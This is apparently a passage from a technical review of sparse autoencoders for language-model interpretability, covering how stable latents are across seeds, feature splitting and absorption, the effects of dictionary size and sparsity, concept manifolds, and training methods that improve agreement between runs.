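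They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42 per cent chance of recurring in each run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1 per cent, would have been missing from all eight. Some latents are therefore much more likely to recur than others. The share found in only one SAE fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the results better than one that fell to zero.

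Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure each latent's chance of recurring. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. They called a latent *stable* if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contained a match with a cosine of 0.7 or more, and *unstable* if at most 5 per cent did. About 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. The average latent recurred in about 75 per cent of runs, so the 38 per cent that were neither stable nor unstable recurred in roughly 60 per cent of runs on average.

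The gap between these results and the 35 per cent from Pythia reflects differences in method as well as in the models. Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, recorded activations from the residual stream and did not require the encoders to match. Stability also varies between layers of the same model. In a comparison of GPT-2 layers, 22 per cent of latents were unstable at layer 4 and 3 per cent at layer 10. In the same comparison, 45 per cent of latents at layer 7 were stable and 8 per cent unstable, slightly different from the main result.

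The stability of latents across seeds also depends on how many are active. Lim and colleagues trained three TopK SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70m and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. The stable share was 64 per cent with 64 active latents, 56 per cent with 128, and only 3 per cent with 256. With 256, most latents were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable.

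Longer training reduces instability up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data in their GPT-2 setup from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of latents fell early and then levelled off near 8 per cent. The stable share was still rising at the end, though more slowly, so intermediate latents were still becoming more reliable.

### What the unstable latents do

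Unmatched latents are often interpretable. Paulo and Belrose automatically generated descriptions of latents and tested how well a language model could use them to predict when each latent would be active. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description was 86.5 per cent accurate. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. The researchers picked this pair for its contrast. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but such cases suggest that a single SAE misses some patterns that people would recognise.

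Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 per cent of descriptions of unstable latents and 32.0 per cent of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88 per cent accuracy from the descriptions alone.

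To test how much unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero and measured how good the reconstruction was, then passed it back to GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Unstable latents are active less often than stable ones, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to both reconstruction and prediction.

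The stable latents therefore carry most of the information that matters on average. But an average over ordinary text is a poor measure of a latent's importance in rare situations, because a latent that is active once in 100,000 tokens could determine the model's answer in that case and hardly affect the overall loss.

A latent can have a good description without being part of what the model has learned. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and co-workers showed in 2025 that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can also receive plausible automatic descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this test with a randomly initialised GPT-2, and the descriptions could still score highly. Even a random network passes on information about its input tokens, so a latent may respond to a particular word although the network has learned nothing about it. However, the share of latents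 that were stable across seeds collapsed over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Measuring stability therefore revealed a difference that was not visible in the description scores.

### The same subspace, different axes

A latent can fail to recur even if the other dictionary covers the same part of activation space. Suppose one SAE has latents along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has these latents:

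(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

These three directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, so both dictionaries span the whole space. But no latent in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so the share of recurring latents is zero even though the two subspaces are identical. This is what Gerasimov and colleagues mean by different choices of basis within a shared subspace. Sparsity can determine the basis if the activations often lie along a few particular axes, but not if they spread evenly through the space.

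To look for shared subspaces in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the *effective rank* of each group of latents, which is roughly the number of dimensions they occupy, with less weight on dimensions they hardly use. In groups of equal size, the effective rank was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 80% to 81% for stable ones. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions worked nearly as well on another.

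These results show that the unstable latents are not random directions. But the region they share is "low-rank" only in a relative sense, because it has about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768. A random 475-dimensional subspace would contain 62 per cent of the squared length of a typical vector in the full space, so knowing the shared region narrows down an individual latent only a little.

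Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic example in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. Eight features were active at a time. This dictionary fails the spark condition because so many features lie in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 in the plane recurred only about 25 per cent of the time.

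The example shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable. However, rotation within the plane would not by itself produce such a low rate. If a second SAE had 20 latents at random angles in that plane, at least one would be within 46 degrees of a given direction more than 99 per cent of the time. The SAEs must therefore have used few latents for the plane or mixed its directions with others.

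Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded parts of a dictionary were more likely to recur across seeds. They had expected the opposite, because crowded regions leave more room for rotation. They measured crowding by a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Ranking latents by crowding alone placed a random stable latent above a random unstable one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when ranking by how often each latent was active.

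The activity of stable latents in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary had a median correlation of 0.95 with that of their matches, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. This suggests that crowded latents do not recur only because some neighbour happens to lie within 46 degrees. These findings are compatible with a shared subspace if unstable latents are spread thinly through it, but they rule out the simple claim that crowding causes instability.

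Nobody has yet measured how much of the instability comes from different axes in a shared subspace. Evidence from GPT-2 supports this as one cause of instability among the unstable latents, which make up about a tenth of the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that it causes every case.

### Pooling the latents that recur

One can combine latents that recur reliably across runs into a single dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining latent recurred. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 latents that recurred most often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

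The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. It scored slightly higher on detecting concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and on automatic interpretability (0.850 against 0.818), but lower on two tests that remove latents to change a classifier's behaviour (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107). An SAE built from the *least* recurrent latents did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

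The dictionary is highly stable at the start because this method selects latents that other runs have already found. The brief training then made some of these latents less likely to recur in other runs, so optimising reconstruction can favour directions that other seeds do not find. The experiment uses several complete training runs to make one dictionary, so it does not show that a single run could do as well. A stronger test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them.

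### Do TopK or ReLU SAEs agree more?

Song and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion than Paulo and Belrose. They trained seven types of SAE with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, and four of those types had the following scores on Pythia and on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google:

| SAE type | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 |
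| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| ReLU | 0.474 | 0.572 |

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch rather than the number for each input. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

TopK is clearly ahead of ReLU on both models. But Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at the same sparsity, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same:

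| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With about the same number of active latents, ReLU SAEs explain less of the variance than TopK SAEs (0.833 against 0.892), so they may be more stable partly because they leave out details that vary between seeds. This does not fully explain the difference, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active latents is still much more stable than the TopK SAE with 32, although their explained variance is nearly the same. JumpReLU is also more stable than TopK when both have an explained variance of 0.902.

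The difference in metrics doesn't resolve the conflict either. In Gerasimov and colleagues' sparser ReLU SAEs, 81 per cent of latents had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95 per cent of runs. Even if all other matches had a cosine of zero, the average would be at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.54, which is higher than Song and colleagues' 0.474 for ReLU SAEs on Pythia. One-to-one matching could lower the 0.54 slightly, but Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs probably did agree more across runs than Song and colleagues' did.

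Dead latents, which are almost never active, may explain part of this difference. PW-MCC averages over all latents, including dead ones, which may stay close to their random starting directions. Song and colleagues report more dead latents in their ReLU SAEs than in their TopK SAEs. Dead latents cannot have been common in Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, because a dead latent would normally count as unstable and only 0.3 per cent of latents did. But for dead latents to explain the whole gap on Pythia, about half of Song and colleagues' ReLU latents would have to be dead.

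Sparsity may also affect PW-MCC. Song and colleagues chose the setting with the highest PW-MCC for each type of SAE, so they did not compare the types at equal sparsity. On Pythia, the best TopK SAE had 20 active latents, the fewest they tried, and the best ReLU SAE used the strongest penalty. A stronger penalty might have improved its score. The weaker penalties in their range can leave many latents active. When Ghosh and colleagues used the same range on Gemma-2-2B, the two weakest penalties left about 1,290 and 914 latents active per token.

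Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless found more agreement between ReLU SAEs. When they compared SAEs trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens, 47 per cent of ReLU latents and 29 per cent of BatchTopK latents passed the strict test. This comparison is weaker evidence about seeds than it appears, because in two of the three example pairs they list, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights. Starting weights can strongly affect matching. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed, and they warn that matches previously found between its layers probably depend on this.

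The language model could also explain the conflict, since both seed comparisons that favour ReLU used GPT-2. But *Beyond SAEs* reported a high ReLU score for a larger Pythia model, which suggests that ReLU dictionaries can agree well on Pythia models too. Differences in training, including how each study prevents dead latents, seem a more likely explanation, but no experiment has separated them. Doing so would require training both types on the same model at several matched sparsity levels, leaving out dead latents, and reporting both the average cosine and the share above 0.7.

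### A useful description or a training problem

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one useful decomposition among many. They attribute the disagreement between dictionaries to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change to the weights can improve), so different starting weights can lead to different optima. The abrupt cut-off in TopK may make this worse, because a tiny change in an activation can replace one active latent with another.

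Song and colleagues argue that better design and training can reduce the disagreement. They want researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and argue that consistency scores of about 0.80 are already possible. They do not claim that such scores prove the dictionary is unique, because nobody can verify the theorem's assumptions about the data on a real language model.

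The GPT-2 results give some support to both views. Much of the instability comes from the method rather than the model, since the unstable share ranged from 0.3 to 11.8 per cent depending on the type of SAE and its sparsity, even though the activations were the same. But training the main TopK setup for longer did not remove the instability, and even among the most stable ReLU SAEs, 19 per cent of latents recurred in fewer than 95 per cent of runs.

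Agreement between runs also cannot show that a dictionary is correct. Runs would agree perfectly if they all used the same random decoder and never trained it. A training objective could also lead every seed to the same mistake, such as an "animal" latent that is always inactive on texts about dogs. Song and colleagues accept this limit and recommend separate tests of whether the latents reflect what the model computes.

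In the TopK SAEs on Pythia, common latents also matched much more closely across seeds than rare ones. Matched latents that were active more than about 27,000 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.964, compared with 0.514 for those active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens. A dictionary can therefore have a high average similarity and still be unreliable for rare features, and a feature that represents deception might well be rare.

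## Dictionaries of different sizes and sparsity levels

Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many latents it has and how many may be active at once, and both choices affect which parts it finds in the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. The squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 for the smallest to 1.14 for the largest, but the average number of active latents per token stayed between 35 and 44. The larger SAEs therefore describe each activation with about as many latents as the smaller ones, drawn from a much larger dictionary.

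### Feature splitting

Some of the extra latents are narrower versions of a latent in a smaller dictionary. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, they found three latents in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting with the first letters of words. In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent responds to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". A classifier that uses both latents recognises L-words much better than one that uses either alone, and the researchers use this improvement to detect splits. They consider such splits mostly harmless because both latents are easy to find and together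 cover the general feature.

Splitting can lower the sparsity penalty without adding any information. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them for a blue square, while a dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. The L1 penalty also falls, as it did when one latent covered both "animal" and "dog". The "blue" latent has split into "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", although the network represents colour and shape separately.

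A split therefore doesn't show that the model has finer features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and co-workers in which the data had two true features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two latents over a wide range of penalty strengths.

### Feature absorption

In *feature absorption*, a general latent stops responding to some inputs that contain its feature, and a more specific latent supplies the general feature's direction on those inputs. The "animal" latent that was inactive on texts about dogs was an example. Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent at layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S" and responded to most such tokens, but not to "short", where a latent for that word was active instead.

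To show why training favours this, Chanin and colleagues consider two perpendicular directions of length one, f₁ for "starts with S" and f₂ for "short". The second feature occurs only with the first, and both have strength 1. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- Latent 1 reads along f₁ − δ·f₂ and writes along f₁.
- Latent 2 reads along f₂ and writes along f₂ + δ·f₁.

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction | L1 penalty |
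|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | f₁ | 1 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | f₁ + f₂ | 2 − δ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the penalty on the second input falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises. If q is the share of inputs that contain both features, each small increase in δ lowers the average penalty by q times that increase. At δ = 1, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short".

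In the proof, the length of latent 2's writing direction can exceed one, which overstates the saving for most SAEs. If the length is fixed at one, latent 2's activation rises to √(1 + δ²), and the penalty becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This penalty still decreases steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1, but only from 2 to 1.41.

As Shi and colleagues point out, the proof compares only the solutions in this family, so it doesn't establish that the best possible SAE absorbs features. But training experiments support the argument. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. It recovered them perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

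Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied slightly, the general latent still activated on inputs with both features at strength 1, but at 0.22 instead of 1. The specific latent supplied the other 0.78 of the general direction, and the general latent adjusted the total. Even when the specific feature occurred on its own 5 per cent of the time, the general latent fell to 0.67 on inputs with both. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, reports that partial absorption is also common in language-model SAEs.

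In the "short" example, the specific latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that a trained classifier uses to detect initial S. This was about a fifth of the general latent's cosine, but the specific latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the classifier's direction. Removing the specific latent sharply reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter, but removing only the part orthogonal to the classifier's direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" information inside the "short" latent.

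Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in every one. The average rate reached about 35 per cent and was higher in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only cases in which the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent dominates, so it misses partial absorption. It also relies on thresholds set by hand, covers only the spelling task and does not work in the last layers of Gemma-2-2B.

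A latent's most active examples do not reveal absorption, because the latent is correct to be active on them. The errors are inputs on which it should have been active but was not. For example, a "deception" latent could look reliable and still miss a particular kind of deception that has its own latent.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (its units have no smaller parts). To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call *stitching*. An SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent, so terms from two SAEs for the same activations can be combined directly.

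Leask and colleagues call a latent from the larger SAE a *novel latent* if adding it to the smaller SAE reduces the error, which means it carries information the smaller SAE lacks. They call it a *reconstruction latent* if adding it increases the error, because the smaller SAE already represents that information and the combined SAE represents it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, they counted latents with a similarity below 0.7 as novel. A threshold of 0.4 worked better for two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

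Of the 1,536 latents in the larger GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10 per cent. The larger SAE's error is 18 per cent lower than the smaller one's, so information missing from the smaller SAE accounts for about half of the difference.

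Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents with a cosine above the threshold and swapped each connected group together. This usually reduced the number of active latents, as splitting would. By alternating between adding and swapping latents, they moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288.

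Different random seeds do not explain these results, because 94 per cent of latents had a match above 0.7 between two SAEs of the same size.

### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE and had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each direction.

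The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check such decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly in 73 per cent of 1,000 cases, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. The meta-SAE became only slightly worse when the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder.

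Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of atomic features, and that researchers should try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. When they used one latent to detect a known property, such as the sentiment of a review, the best size varied across eight datasets. Larger SAEs tended to do worse on a test that removes concepts by switching latents off. But that test is unreliable. In an audit that Shi and colleagues report, its score varied by 23 per cent when researchers repeated it on the same dictionary.

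A canonical list could still exist even though small SAEs are incomplete, because a large enough SAE might complete it. The meta-SAE is stronger evidence against such a list, but a direction can share components with other directions without being made of them. A model may place Einstein near "scientist" and "German" because these concepts often lead to similar predictions, and still store something specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the decoder directions, and the other 45 per cent may include what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. *MetaSAEs* (2026) proposes a training method to discourage latents that blend several concepts, but accepts that Einstein may warrant a latent.

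Shi and colleagues add that a meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights but does not test how the model uses them. A more direct test would replace the Einstein latent with its meta-latents inside GPT-2 and check whether the model still predicts facts about Einstein.

This reply leaves open the possibility that a model has canonical units, but it doesn't show that SAEs find them. The sparsity penalty still favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

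### Too many latents and too few

On synthetic data, researchers can compare an SAE's size with the true number of features. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 activations with eight features active at a time and trained TopK SAEs with different seeds. They measured how well the latents matched the true directions (recovery) and how well two runs matched each other (agreement), using the average cosine of one-to-one pairs for both:

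| True features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With too many latents, different runs duplicate different features. Suppose a dictionary has three latents for two perpendicular features. One run learns feature 1 twice and feature 2 once, and another learns feature 1 once and feature 2 twice. Both runs recover both features perfectly. But one-to-one matching has to pair the spare copy of feature 1 with the spare copy of feature 2, which has a cosine of 0, so agreement is only 0.67. Recovery also averages over only the best 80 pairs, because there are only 80 true features, while agreement averages over all 160 latents.

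With too few latents, an SAE must leave features out or merge them, and different runs can omit or merge different features, so recovery and agreement both fall. Song and colleagues report a similar experiment with 800 features, 80 latents and 20-dimensional activations, in which recovery was 0.74 and agreement was 0.62. In 20 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 800 others has a cosine of about 0.67, so recovery was only slightly better than chance. The two rows of the table also differ in the number of true features, so the drop between them is not purely an effect of dictionary size.

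One SAE can have too many latents for some topics and too few for others. In another experiment, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten groups, with the second group half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. The number of SAE latents for each group grew faster than the group's frequency, roughly as the frequency to the power of 1.34. By this rule, the most common group would have about 36 of 80 latents and the rarest fewer than two. A larger dictionary can thus duplicate common features while still lacking rare ones, which may contribute to the low overlap between seeds that Paulo and Belrose found in their largest SAEs.

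### Curved families of features

The number of true features may not be well defined when a property varies continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for days of the week formed a loop, and those for ages, temperatures and colours formed other smooth shapes. A shape like this is called a *manifold* if it looks flat at close range, as a small piece of a circle looks like a straight line.

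Suppose a property can take any position on a circle, and only one latent may be active at a time. Seven evenly spaced directions give an average squared error of 6.4 per cent of the activation's squared length, and 14 give 1.7 per cent. Each latent covers one arc, which Bhalla and colleagues call *tiling*. If two latents may be active, three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly. The data therefore do not determine how many latents the circle should have. They do not determine a starting point either, because rotating all the directions by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged. Activations for actual days of the week cluster around seven positions, so some starting points are better than others.

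Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE's latents can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold and is active everywhere on it. In *shattering*, separate latents cover separate regions. In *dilution*, many latents overlap and no small group of them spans the manifold. In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, a TopK SAE moved from shattering through capture to dilution as the number of active latents grew. The same manifold, such as a circle, can thus look like several unrelated features or one group of features, depending on the sparsity setting.

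Five types of SAE trained on Llama, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as dimensions and between 64 and 256 active latents, all failed to capture the manifolds compactly. The explained variance kept rising as the group of latents grew, until the group was much larger than the manifold's dimension, which is a sign of dilution. For days of the week, individual latents responded to particular days, but the boundaries between their regions depended on the type of SAE. Some of the latents for years responded to the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

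Bhalla and colleagues suggest that equally good tilings could explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different latents. On a circle, shifting the starting point of the tiling is not enough to explain this. With seven directions, the closest latents in two tilings are at most 26 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least 0.90, well above the usual threshold of 0.7. Two dictionaries that tile the circle with different numbers of latents would match less well, since some latents would have no partner. Shi and colleagues note that in Bhalla and colleagues' comparisons, decoder directions matched better within individual manifolds than across whole dictionaries, so tiling is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences.

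*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that an SAE can slightly reduce its loss by giving more latents to a circle it already represents. A larger dictionary may therefore use its extra latents to tile common manifolds more finely before it adds rarer features.

### Too few or too many active latents

SAE's *L0* is the average number of latents active for each input. If it is too low, a feature can be present while its latent is switched off, and the other latents then change to compensate. Suppose latent 1 is active whenever feature 1 is present, but no latent is available for feature 2. Both features have strength 1 when present. The direction for latent 1 that gives the lowest squared error is

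f₁ + (p − q)·f₂

where p is the share of inputs with feature 1 that also contain feature 2, and q is the share of inputs without feature 1 that contain feature 2. The decoder's constant vector supplies the amount q. If p is 60 per cent and q is 30 per cent, the best direction is f₁ + 0.3·f₂. If p is 10 per cent, it is f₁ − 0.2·f₂. Latent 1 stays clean only if the two features are unrelated.

A feature can also lack a latent because the dictionary is too small. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports both kinds of mixture in narrow SAEs and attributes them to the reconstruction error. A stronger L1 penalty did not remove the negative mixtures, but an SAE with enough latents learned the true features. Absorption, by contrast, comes from the sparsity penalty and becomes more common in larger dictionaries.

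In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that a low L0 causes mixing even when there are enough latents. They used five perpendicular features, two of them active on average, and made the first positively correlated with the other four. The SAE learned all five features at an L0 of 2, but at 1.8 the latents for the other four each included some of the first feature, even though training started from the correct solution. When the correlation was negative, these latents included a negative amount of the first feature. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly include a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

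In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five active latents had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, a small change towards mixed latents lowers the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which in this case would lead them to reject the correct SAE.

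Too high an L0 also mixes features, because the loss no longer penalizes wasteful combinations. In the 50-feature test, however, many latents stayed correct when L0 was too high, while too low an L0 affected all of them. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully recover. Song and colleagues likewise found that feature recovery was best at the true sparsity and fell faster below it than above it.

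Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine between pairs of latents in one dictionary, because latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. In their synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small groups of latents were also best at detecting known concepts at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

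The figure of 200 is a rough guide. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine hardly changed over a wide range of higher L0 values, so it could be used to rule out very sparse SAEs but not to identify the best one. The best L0 also depends on the test. In the spelling experiments on the same model, single latents detected first letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Different latents may also need different thresholds, in which case no single L0 is right for all of them. Shi and colleagues add that a language model may itself merge correlated features, in which case a mixed latent would describe the model correctly.

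Agreement between seeds is also an unreliable guide to the right L0. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues' sparsest TopK SAEs agreed most across seeds. If those SAEs are too sparse, they may agree partly because the same correlations between features push them towards the same mixtures of features. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction can mean that every run has found the same incomplete set of features.

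## Methods for making learned dictionaries agree

Dictionaries trained from different seeds differ because many possible dictionaries fit the activations about equally well. A training method can narrow the choice by restricting the directions a dictionary can use, by favoring some well-fitting dictionaries over others, as the isometry penalty in the identifiable SAE does, or by sharing information between several training runs.

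### Tying the dictionary to the data

An ordinary SAE can point a latent in any direction. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, instead build every direction out of activations:

D = W·C + Λ

Each row of D is one latent's direction. Fel and colleagues sorted the activations into 32,000 clusters and used the average of each cluster as a row of C, so each row of C is a typical activation. C stays fixed while W and Λ are trained. The weights in each row of W are non-negative and add up to one, so each row of W·C is a weighted average of typical activations. Λ is a correction of limited size.

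The weighted averages of a set of points fill a region called their *convex hull*. Suppose a layer has the activation (1, 1) for texts about dogs, (1, 0) for texts about other animals and (0, 0) for everything else. The hull is the triangle with these points as its corners. It contains no nonzero point along (0, 1), the direction that "dog" adds to "animal", so without Λ no run could learn that direction.

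On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the one-to-one matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs. Explained variance was almost the same, at 89.3 and 89.5 per cent. Runs agree more easily when reconstruction doesn't matter. An older method, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, reached 0.933 but explained only 55.5 per cent of the variance.

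The hull itself may not account for much of the gain. Fel and colleagues standardised the activations, so their average is zero. Zero is then a weighted average of the cluster centres, and as long as the centres vary in every dimension, the hull contains points in every direction. Some of these points lie very close to zero, but a larger latent activation can compensate. The constraint therefore makes some directions harder to reach without excluding any.

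The starting point could matter more. In the published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so each latent starts at a cluster centre. Runs that share their clusters would start from the same dictionary whatever their seed. Repeating the clustering for each run would separate the effect of this shared starting point from that of the constraint. Chance agreement is also higher than usual, because about 17 per cent of the archetypal dictionary's total squared length lies along a single direction, compared with under 1 per cent for the TopK SAE.

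*Aligned Training* (2026) fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction at 1, so that applying the encoder weights to the latent's own output recovers its activation exactly. In ordinary SAEs, this dot product is close to 1 for many latents but close to 0 for a substantial fraction, and those near 0 tend to be uninterpretable. The paper reports better agreement across seeds, better reconstruction and almost no dead latents.

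Another method changes the text used to train the dictionary. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Cho and co-workers argued in 2025 that text from outside sources can differ in part from the text the language model learned from. Their method, FaithfulSAE, trains the dictionary on text that the model generated, and they reported better agreement across seeds. However, generated text may contain few unusual inputs, so a dictionary could become more stable partly because its training text lacks the rare features that cause disagreement.

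### Putting the latents in order

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, must reconstruct activations with the whole dictionary and also with smaller dictionaries nested inside it. The ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues extends this to every possible cut-off. Its loss is

Σ p(ℓ)·‖x − (f₁·d₁ + … + f_ℓ·d_ℓ)‖²

where the sum runs over the cut-offs ℓ, and p(ℓ) is the weight of each one. A Matryoshka SAE uses only a handful of cut-offs.

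Suppose two perpendicular features have strength 1 when present, and one is present in 80 per cent of inputs and the other in 20 per cent. With both latents, the reconstruction is perfect in either order. With only the first latent, the average error is 0.2 if it represents the common feature and 0.8 if it represents the rare one. The loss is therefore lower when the common feature comes first.

The order of the latents is a harmless ambiguity that matching already removes, so an ordered loss improves agreement after matching only if it also changes which directions the latents learn. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that such a loss recovers the true directions and codes exactly, provided the dictionary meets the spark condition, the strengths are non-negative and the true features are sorted by frequency.

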